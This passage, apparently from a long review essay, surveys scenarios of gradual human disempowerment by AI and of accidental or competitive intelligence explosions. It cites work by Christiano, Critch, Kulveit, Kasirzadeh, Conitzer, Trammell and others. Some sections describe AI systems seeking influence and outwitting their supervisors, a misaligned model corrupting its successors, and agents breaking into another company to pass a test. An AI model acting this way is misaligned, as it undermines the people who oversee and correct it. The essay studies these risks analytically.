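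The failure would probably begin with an outside shock, such as a war or a cyberattack. The first few systems to fail would make conditions stranger for the others, causing more failures. Markets and electricity grids can fail in similar cascades, but engineers can repair a grid after a blackout. Here, people would be left with capable systems that were still seeking influence and that they probably couldn't remove. Control could also disappear without visible destruction. Military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces don't follow it, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

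Both of Christiano's stories assume that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people want, and that AI eventually outthinks the people supervising it. A fast takeoff would make both problems worse, but Christiano is worried about them even if people have several years. With a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside one laboratory instead of across society.

### A web of automated firms

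*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a catastrophe that no single person or machine causes. Technology companies start selling software that recommends business decisions. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with one another, because they can make deals faster than people can. One of these firms develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers have received very generous retirement packages.

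Critch calls these firms the "production web". They sell people plentiful goods at very low prices, so courts are hard to persuade that they do harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives threaten human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines can do without.

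Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and prosper, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Both versions end the same way because competition rewards automation no matter who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

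Aligning or closing one company may therefore achieve little, because others would take its place. Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well. Tight coupling, one of Perrow's conditions for normal accidents, can grow through the same kind of process, because engineers often patch a tightly coupled system by coupling its parts even more tightly.

How far competition would displace people depends on how much keeping them involved slows a firm's growth. If a fully automated firm grows by 12% a year, and a firm that starts at the same size grows by 10% because it stops to consult people, the slower firm still has about a third of their combined business after forty years. If the automated firm grows by 20% a year instead, the slower one has 3%. Critch's story requires something like the larger gap in growth rates, which is plausible in trades where speed decides who gets the contract,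 but less obviously so across a whole economy.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't function without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society so far has needed people to function.

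In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies make what people want largely because people earn the money to pay for it. If AI does the work, much of that income stops reaching workers, and businesses have less reason to serve them. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not be evidence that workers were safe.

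Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If they mistreat people badly enough, they risk losing revenue, and the police may refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue suggest what happens when governments need their people less, because these states can more easily ignore citizens who pay little tax. The comparison has limits, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy. But Norwegians also work and pay taxes, which should protect them if the argument is right.

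Culture also depends on people, so a custom or ideology that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with that community. This limits how harmful a custom or ideology can become, but the limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas by themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another only moves the problem from one to the other. For example, the state could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs. But those people would no longer pay the taxes that gave the state a reason to listen to them, and companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby the state and influence public opinion.

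In this account, society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none seeks power. The AI has to be cheaper or better than people at nearly all work, which is a demanding condition, but it needn't be far beyond human ability at any of it. People might grow richer while losing their say over the economy. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer meet their basic needs.

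Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. That estimate is a personal judgement. The paper gives good reasons to think AI would weaken people's bargaining position, but these don't establish a probability of extinction.

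### Small harms that end in collapse

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The paper's main example of this is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

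She explains how this could happen using systems analysis, which follows a disturbance through four steps:

1. A perturbation starts the process, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. Its effects propagate through a network, as other systems that depend on the model receive its errors.
3. The effects compound or cascade. Other systems build on the errors and make them larger, and some of the results return to the first model as new input.
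4. A catastrophic transition follows if the system crosses a threshold. A small further disturbance then changes the whole system abruptly, like glass shattering under increasing pressure.

A superintelligence could also cause damage through these steps, but it would be a single source affecting almost everything at once. On the accumulative path, many ordinary AI systems each disturb part of society. The damage combines, and society gradually becomes less able to correct itself.

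Kasirzadeh's illustrative scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Attackers use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

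Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the build-up takes years but the collapse is sudden, as it was at Knight Capital. A healthier society might have recovered from the same cyberattack after a terrible week. It is less clear that the scenario describes a loss of control rather than a general disaster. Critch's firms keep running and ignore people, whereas the institutions in Kasirzadeh's scenario break down, presumably along with much of the AI.

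Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but not that societies can't recover from them.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and proposes a network of monitors, like the regulators who watch for risks to the whole financial system. She leaves for later work the question of which thresholds the monitors should watch, so for now the hypothesis is easier to illustrate with examples than to test.

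### What each account requires

The table compares how advanced and how badly behaved the AI has to be:

| Account | Must the AI be misaligned? | Must it be superhuman? | How does control end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, measurable goals | Yes, because it pursues poor substitutes for what people want | Yes, eventually | Slowly |
| Christiano, influence-seeking systems | Yes | Yes, enough to outwit its supervisors | Usually suddenly |
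| Critch, production web | At least slightly | At running firms, but not at everything | Slowly |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | No, but it must compete with people at nearly all work | Slowly |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative hypothesis | No | No | Suddenly, after a slow build-up |

The entry for Critch is open to dispute because critics regard the story as ordinary misalignment. They argue that automated firms that really served their shareholders would presumably use their wealth to keep those shareholders alive. Critch's text partly supports them, since it describes the firms' true objectives as opaque sets of parameters left over from early training.

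Grey and Segerie write that systemic risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly. This is true of the accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, but not of Christiano's. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, but lists the AI's competence as variable. That seems right, since a society could become fragile by relying on mediocre systems.

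### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that society slides towards disaster with little opposition in their scenarios, while history suggests that people would organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

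He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. A global and permanent loss of influence would have to happen despite all these differences. Within a country, people whose jobs depend on AI companies might defend the technology against those it had displaced, and the conflict could change the direction of AI development.

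Jedlička's criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the build-up zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she mentions citizens who resist surveillance. But in her account, their resistance only leads governments to watch them more closely, so Jedlička's main point still holds.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. Expectations alone can have large effects. For example, a bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. With AI, the belief could instead prevent what people expect, for example if fear of a singularity led governments to halt the research. A social singularity could therefore happen without a technological one following.

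However, resistance doesn't guarantee control. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also concedes that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues adds a further difficulty, because workers whom machines have already replaced can no longer stop production by striking. A smooth, unopposed decline does look unlikely, but people would have to resist while they still had something to withhold, such as their work.

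### Warnings and second chances

Another objection is that capable, aligned AI would warn people in time. If an automated chief executive really served its owners, it would notice that the company was ceasing to benefit them and tell them. AI advisers could also help companies and governments negotiate ways to avoid losing control. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with competition.

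This reply works well when the danger is hidden, but less well when everybody already knows about it. Suppose a company's rivals have stopped requiring human approval for most decisions. Its board might read a clear warning from its own AI and still drop the requirement, because the company is losing contracts by keeping it. Every board might prefer that all of them slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone would lose too much business. Good advice would then help only if it led to an enforceable agreement.

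Critics also argue that people can correct a slow decline because it is slow. Sienicki and Sienicki account for this by defining people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. By this definition, a country that has automated its ministries but could retrain officials within five years is not permanently disempowered.

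Extra time helps only if people notice the problem and can still act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease so subtly that people don't notice until they have given up their authority. People can also lose the ability to take back control. If 5% of the officials who can do a job without AI retire each year and nobody replaces them, 36% remain after twenty years and 13% after forty. Each year's retirements would look normal, even though losing the last few officials would matter far more than losing the first few.

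### Measuring disempowerment

Researchers have begun to look for signs of disempowerment in everyday use of AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that might distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, because someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting a satellite navigator can still go where they want.

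Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. Rates were higher in personal subjects such as relationships and health. Some people asked Claude to write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and apparently sent them with little or no change. Some users who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

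Even a low rate can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If each user had one conversation a week and one conversation in 2,000 were severe, there would be 400,000 severe cases every week. The real rate for ChatGPT could be higher or lower.

More worryingly, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is a small, real example of the gap Christiano describes between what people can measure and what they want. A company can easily count thumbs-up ratings and train its models to get more of them, but it can't easily measure whether users still make up their own minds a year later. Sharma and colleagues add that some people may want to defer to an AI.

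Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, most clearly after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people leaving ratings may also have changed, and the study can't separate these explanations.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also studied individuals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whole institutions. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers, and the later one suggests a connection. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI. If such teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work reflects human values less faithfully, the economy could start to drift away from those values. We can't tell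 from the conversations whether this is happening.

To detect a gradual loss of control, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complex legislation becomes. Statisticians already publish labour's share of national income. A long fall from about 60% would support the researchers' account, although weaker unions or other ordinary causes could also produce one. If AI took over most office work and labour's share hardly moved, that would be strong evidence against the economic part of their argument.

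## Could an intelligence explosion start by accident?

An intelligence explosion might begin gradually, through many ordinary decisions, without anyone choosing to start one. People could also lose control gradually without an intelligence explosion.

### A network that wakes up

In 1993 Vinge described four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Scientists might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, link people to computers so closely that the pair counted as superhuman, or improve the human brain biologically. He also suggested that a large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity, which nobody would need to design.

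Vinge thought people were already increasing their own intelligence, mostly without recognising it, because anything that helps them find or share information adds a little to it. For example, he believed the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity if their operators hadn't been able to get help on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He expected the start of an intelligence explosion to surprise even the researchers involved, who might think they were only adjusting some parameters.

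"Wake up" suggests consciousness, but an explosion doesn't require it. The network would have to meet these conditions:

1. The network and its users can solve problems that no member could solve alone.
2. Those problems include how to improve the network.
3. Each improvement makes the network better at finding the next one, and the gains don't shrink too quickly.

The internet met the first two conditions long ago, since its users jointly write much of the software it runs on. But for most of its history, improving the network only connected the same human brains more efficiently, and no intelligence explosion followed even as billions of people joined. AI agents could change this, because an improvement can now add workers to the network or make existing ones more capable.

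Vinge wrote that if people couldn't automate the design work behind better hardware, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever wake up. So even on his account, connecting many machines isn't enough, because the machines also have to do design work. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face formed a network that nobody had planned, but they never improved the models they ran on.

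### Many small steps

A newer version of Vinge's idea starts with companies that automate their research one task at a time. AI first writes the code, then produces training data, then monitors the experiments and eventually helps choose them. Each step saves time, and none looks like the start of an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how such steps could add up. They study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Whether this happens depends on the combined strength of many feedback loops. They calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the effects along it. For example, if a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable speeds up research by 0.6%, the loop has a strength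 of 0.3. In their simpler models, progress accelerates if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. This total plays the same role as the power p in the earlier growth equation.

Feedback loops can also run through more than one company. Suppose one firm writes AI software and another designs chips. A 1% improvement in either firm's technology speeds up its own further progress by 0.7% and the other firm's by 0.25%. The combined effect is 0.95%, so growth would slow down if staff and spending stayed the same. Then each firm makes the ordinary business decision to use the other's newest tools, and the 0.25% rises to 0.35%. The combined effect is now 1.05%, and growth accelerates, although neither firm would have reached the 1% threshold alone.

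Davidson and colleagues find that such spillovers matter, because automating research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Forethought considers acceleration even more likely with all three together. These estimates are based on judgement rather than measurement, but they suggest that someone who watches only the software loop could miss the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

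According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI hasn't crossed the threshold yet. They estimate that to cross it, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the figure at around 9% since coding agents appeared and think it has been increasing. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the gap is small enough that better data could eliminate it.

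Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the loops can weaken again. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI becomes excellent at improving one of them. Even if it makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Progress then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where researchers can check results with little effort. Companies that automate whatever is easiest could therefore start a spurt without meaning to. Somebody would probably have to work deliberately on the parts that are harder to automate to turn the spurt into an explosion.

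### Why nobody might notice

The pace of progress changes little when the combined effect passes 1. Suppose the technology in the example of the two firms has just taken twelve months to double. The next doubling takes about 12.4 months if the combined effect is 0.95 and about 11.6 months if it is 1.05. A late delivery of chips could easily hide that difference.

The threshold also depends on what would happen if companies stopped adding staff and chips, which they haven't done. Progress can therefore speed up before AI crosses the threshold, just because companies are spending more. AI can also cross it without any obvious break in the trend.

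Outsiders lack the data to tell which is happening. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much of that spending goes on running AI for research. Chan and colleagues add that companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. They also admit it is hard to define exactly when an intelligence explosion begins.

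Even complete records at each company might not be enough. In the example of the two firms, the threshold depends on how the firms affect each other, which neither has a reason to calculate. Economic statistics might not help either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. If only the narrow ones accelerated, the rest of the economy could look normal for some time.

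People could still notice the acceleration later, but how long they would have depends on how far past the threshold the loops go. If the combined effect stays at 1.05 and the first doubling takes twelve months, the model reaches its singularity in about 29 years. At 1.5, it takes less than three and a half years. An unnoticed crossing is therefore dangerous mainly if companies keep automating afterwards because nothing seems to have changed.

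*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a meeting in October 2026 at which AI researchers and others tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. They first had to ask what would count as self-improvement. If AI does all the work but people approve each step, those people may eventually stop understanding the steps and keep approving them because the AI argues that they are safe. Conitzer notes that people may never make a distinct decision to start self-improvement unless they draw a clear red line.

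### One machine or many services?

In the traditional picture, a single machine rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. Such a process would be hard to start without noticing, since somebody would have to build the machine and let it change itself. An accidental start is more plausible if the improvement is spread over many systems.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that automating AI research task by task is a more direct route to rapid improvement than building a machine that rewrites itself. AI research consists of separate tasks, such as designing training methods, building tests and searching for better network structures, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. As developers automate more of these tasks, improvements in AI feed back into research faster, but this feedback runs through the whole research and development process rather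 than through any one machine. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services" because one of the services is developing new services. The process could produce a machine that rewrites itself, but would not need one.

Drexler wrote that the mechanisms behind a possible explosion were "already in operation", and he thought people had become complacent because they were waiting for a machine that could rewrite itself. His account is therefore more worrying about how an explosion might begin. He is more hopeful about control, because developers can inspect and test the separate tasks, and each version of a system they release can be a fixed piece of software. A translation service may need enormous knowledge of the world, but it doesn't need plans for what the world should become. Drexler also thinks fast basic research can run with little human guidance while people carefully manage its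 applications.

These are good reasons to think that people could control each service, but much weaker reasons to think that anyone could control the speed of the whole system, since nobody runs it. A limited task also doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. The agents at OpenAI broke into another company when their only task was to pass a test.

Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that the general model in his report still fitted reality quite well four years later, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he expected. One difference that matters a lot for safety is that the same language model can translate a letter, write a training program and attack a server, so dividing the work into separate services no longer separates the abilities.

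In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further, arguing that the picture of a single mind growing ever more intelligent is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

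They also found that models trained only to reason accurately began to produce internal debates that tested different points of view against one another. Encouraging these debates improved accuracy on hard problems. This supports their view that good reasoning is partly social, but the debates take place inside one model that one company trains and owns. A company could therefore still build something that behaves like a single, very capable system.

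Evans and colleagues also say that the intelligence explosion is, in a sense, already here. They use the term much more broadly than Good did, counting writing, which took thousands of years to spread and didn't redesign the people who used it. Past leaps in intelligence are weak evidence about whether the next one must be social, because no earlier society could copy or edit a mind directly, as engineers can with software.

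The paper's most useful example of an accidental start is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts well without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. An engineer who automates one research task could be in the same position.

The two pictures also suggest different ways to keep control. People could try to switch off or confine a single self-improving machine. If improvement is spread across many firms, stopping one of them may achieve little, as in Critch's story of automated companies. But there may also be no single system that resists human control. Evans and colleagues propose giving agents defined roles and having them check one another, much as courts work regardless of who the judge is. They fear that policies aimed at a single superintelligent machine would guard against something that may never exist.

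### Why self-improvement makes control harder

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous, and they apply whether or not anyone meant to start it.

Self-improvement could speed up AI's abilities more than it speeds up safety research, a company's own deliberations or society's response, so risks may grow faster than safeguards. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Political institutions may be slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

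A single misaligned system could also deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the successors and warn that people who take less part in the research will lose the opportunity and skill to spot it. Removing the original system wouldn't fix the successors it had already corrupted.

Ord's third reason is that each new model may be too large a jump for society to learn from the one before. If a company releases a model every six months and progress becomes ten times as fast, each release contains five years of progress at the old pace. People would never see the harm that the models in between might have caused, so they could not prepare for it.

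Finally, the leader could pull far ahead. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the normal pace, which makes it more likely that one company or country dominates the rest.

An accidental start across many firms would reduce some of these dangers. A corrupted system could reach fewer successors if companies trained their models independently, and a leading company would gain less if its rivals used the same tools. Frequent small improvements would also give people more chances to learn. But the mismatch between risks and safeguards would remain and probably get worse, because people can't prepare for an acceleration they haven't noticed.

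### Somebody is trying to start one

One objection is that it would be odd to call an intelligence explosion accidental after so much planning and spending. Leading companies say openly that they want to automate AI research, and according to Chan and colleagues, they are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Conitzer names several start-ups devoted to self-improvement, including one called Recursive.

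The amount of computing needed also makes a purely accidental start less likely. Conitzer asked a public AI system to train a language model from scratch, with almost no instructions. It did so easily and improved the model when he asked, but the result was far weaker than the system that made it, as he expected given how little computing it could use. It is becoming easy for an ordinary user to trigger these steps by typing a sentence, but producing a better successor still takes more chips than people would use without noticing.

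Proposals to slow AI research likewise assume that people can choose its speed. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow development, not an immediate pause. Some signed despite serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

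*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. However, the statement says that the necessary tools don't exist and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories believed that people could choose the pace together, but they didn't think anyone was in a position to do so yet.

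In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei makes a more specific proposal. He opposes a general pause but wants the government to be able to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This wait would set a minimum time between generations, ruling out the ever-shorter rounds that a true singularity needs. It would also create the clear decision point that Conitzer says is missing. But a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait, because no single model would count as much stronger than the last.

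Conitzer uses a simple game to show why companies might go ahead even if they all think it is a mistake. Starting self-improvement brings a company a benefit of 1. If anyone starts, every company suffers expected damage of 1.5, and a second start adds no further damage. One company's results are then:

| | The other company starts | The other company holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **It starts** | −0.5 | −0.5 |
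| **It holds back** | −1.5 | 0 |

Each company does best to hold back if the other holds back, and to start if the other starts, because then the damage will happen anyway. There are therefore two stable outcomes, both companies holding back and both starting, although everyone prefers the first.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. They have always lit tiny candles without trouble. When the shops have only large candles, which are far more dangerous, each neighbour lights one because they expect the other to carry on as before. Similarly, companies used to racing on ordinary AI may continue into self-improvement out of habit. The outcome depends on the payoffs assumed in the game, and a company that expects less damage may want to start self-improvement whatever its rivals do. But the game shows how companies could drift into a bad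 outcome even though each acts deliberately.

### Unintended acts and unintended results

A mistake can be an unintended act or an intended act with an unintended result, and Knight Capital made both kinds. Its staff accidentally missed a server when installing new software. They then deliberately removed the new software from the other servers, which unintentionally made the losses worse.

An intelligence explosion would almost certainly be more like the second mistake. Even in Vinge's network, people would intend each improvement in how they share information, but not the creation of a superhuman intelligence. The two firms in the earlier example would intend to buy better tools. The leading AI companies intend much more, since they are trying to automate AI research and many of their staff expect this to speed up progress. But they might not intend how fast progress accelerates, when the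 acceleration starts, or the loss of control over the result.

An intelligence explosion is therefore unlikely to start while nobody is trying to build self-improving AI. One could much more plausibly start earlier than its builders planned, because the threshold for an explosion depends on feedback loops that nobody measures properly. If people then lost control, the loss would still be accidental in the sense that nobody chose it.

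A second technician could have caught the missed server, and better measurements could warn companies that don't realise how close they are to the threshold. These safeguards would do much less to stop a company that knows where the threshold is and wants to cross it before its rivals. To hold back, that company would need a reason to believe its rivals would wait too.

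## Do gradual failures support or strain the case for a sudden takeoff?

Three Mile Island, Knight Capital and the break-in at Hugging Face show that people can accidentally lose control of a complicated system. The case for a sudden takeoff depends instead on how fast machines can improve machines. Gradual failures therefore provide little evidence about whether a takeoff is coming, but quite a lot about how well people would cope with one.

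### Could anyone still stop it?

One argument that gradual failures support the case runs as follows:

1. To halt an intelligence explosion, people have to recognise it and know what to switch off.
2. Relying on AI for years leaves fewer people who can do either.
3. So if an explosion begins after years of reliance, people are less likely to halt it.

The second premise is plausible, and the loss of skill could begin before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals stop investing in abilities they expect machines to take over. A laboratory that expects AI to run its experiments in two years has little reason to spend five years training a junior researcher.

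The first premise is weaker, because stopping a research run may take only someone with authority over the data centre. Chan and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance with data-centre operators how to pause particular automated research jobs. Such a pause would leave existing models running, so hospitals and tax offices that depend on them would lose nothing immediately. The erosion of skill matters more for the decision to stop, because people who no longer follow the research may not see a reason to interrupt it.

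The conclusion is about what happens once an explosion has begun. It affects the chance of a completed takeoff only by removing one of Chalmers's defeaters, which are things that could prevent a takeoff. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an explosion starts, and a 50% chance that people would halt it. The chance that an explosion starts and runs its course is then 15%. If the chance of people halting it is only 25%, that figure rises to about 23%, even though the machines are no better at improving themselves.

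Gradual reliance could also make a sudden catastrophe easier to cause. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides the path from rising intelligence to catastrophe into steps, each of which can be fast or slow. In one case, something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists, and only a narrow permission check protects it. A power grid that AI has gradually come to run might be an example. An AI that got past the check could do great harm at once, whereas one that first had to develop a new physical technology would need time for testing, however intelligent it was.

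### Would competition start it sooner?

Another argument for support concerns the pressure to automate:

1. Competition pushes companies to hand work to AI before they can do so safely.
2. Handing over AI research is what could start an intelligence explosion.
3. So competition could start one sooner.

Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this applies to his own company. A leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but its lead also accelerates the field.

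The argument works for when an explosion would happen, but it doesn't show that one is possible. If the returns to research effort are too low, companies that hurry will just find this out earlier. Competition also takes resources away from research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes laboratories that have to earn revenue from new chips to pay for the next ones, and chips that are serving customers can't run experiments. An explosion that started earlier would probably start with fewer chips, which might make it slower.

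### Does complexity slow the machines down too?

The main argument that gradual failures strain the case turns Perrow's ideas on the laboratory itself:

1. Large, complex systems are hard to coordinate and break in ways nobody foresaw.
2. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers would be such a system.
3. So self-improvement would slow down or stall.

Interconnects borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, but not many people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and very few could for 300. The agents also resemble one another, so adding more produces more repetition. Interconnects therefore expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Ord also allows that growth could level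 off well before a system reaches the best possible design, because the system strains under its own size or complexity.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the most precise version. Useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. There are three possible outcomes:

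- If the coordinating technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion proceeds as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

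This limit may be invisible until it takes effect. Suppose a laboratory's AI workforce doubles every six months, while the number of AI researchers it can usefully coordinate doubles every year and starts at sixteen times the workforce. The limit makes no difference for four years. After that, the useful workforce doubles only once a year, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier record. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question, and proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem to find out when extra agents stop helping.

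AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read one another's experiment logs without years of training. In July, roughly 1,200 agents organised themselves on a message board, which suggests that agents can divide up work without a person assigning every task. But similar agents make similar mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

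Mistakes can also spread. In Vaid's experiments, almost every agent that saw an accepted cheat copied it, and a false result could spread the same way in a research laboratory. If a conclusion rests on twenty automated findings, each independently right 99% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 82%. If each is right 95% of the time, the chance falls to 36%.

But Perrow's theory gives reason to doubt that such errors would wreck the process. He classed universities as complex but loosely coupled, and AI research is more like a university than a reactor. A failed training run wastes computing power and weeks of work, but the laboratory still has its previous model and can try again. Automation could tighten the coupling. If a model starts building its successor within hours, people have little time to catch a flaw before the model passes it on. Research might then become more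 accident-prone as it accelerated.

Complexity is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeoff within days, but a weaker reason to doubt one within months. A collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes would probably do more than complexity to stop AI research, by cutting off its electricity, but it would itself be a loss of control.

### Do accidents make people more careful?

Failures could also slow a takeoff through people's reactions to them:

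1. Accidents will do visible harm before any explosion.
2. People who have seen the harm will restrain AI development.
3. So a sudden takeoff becomes less likely.

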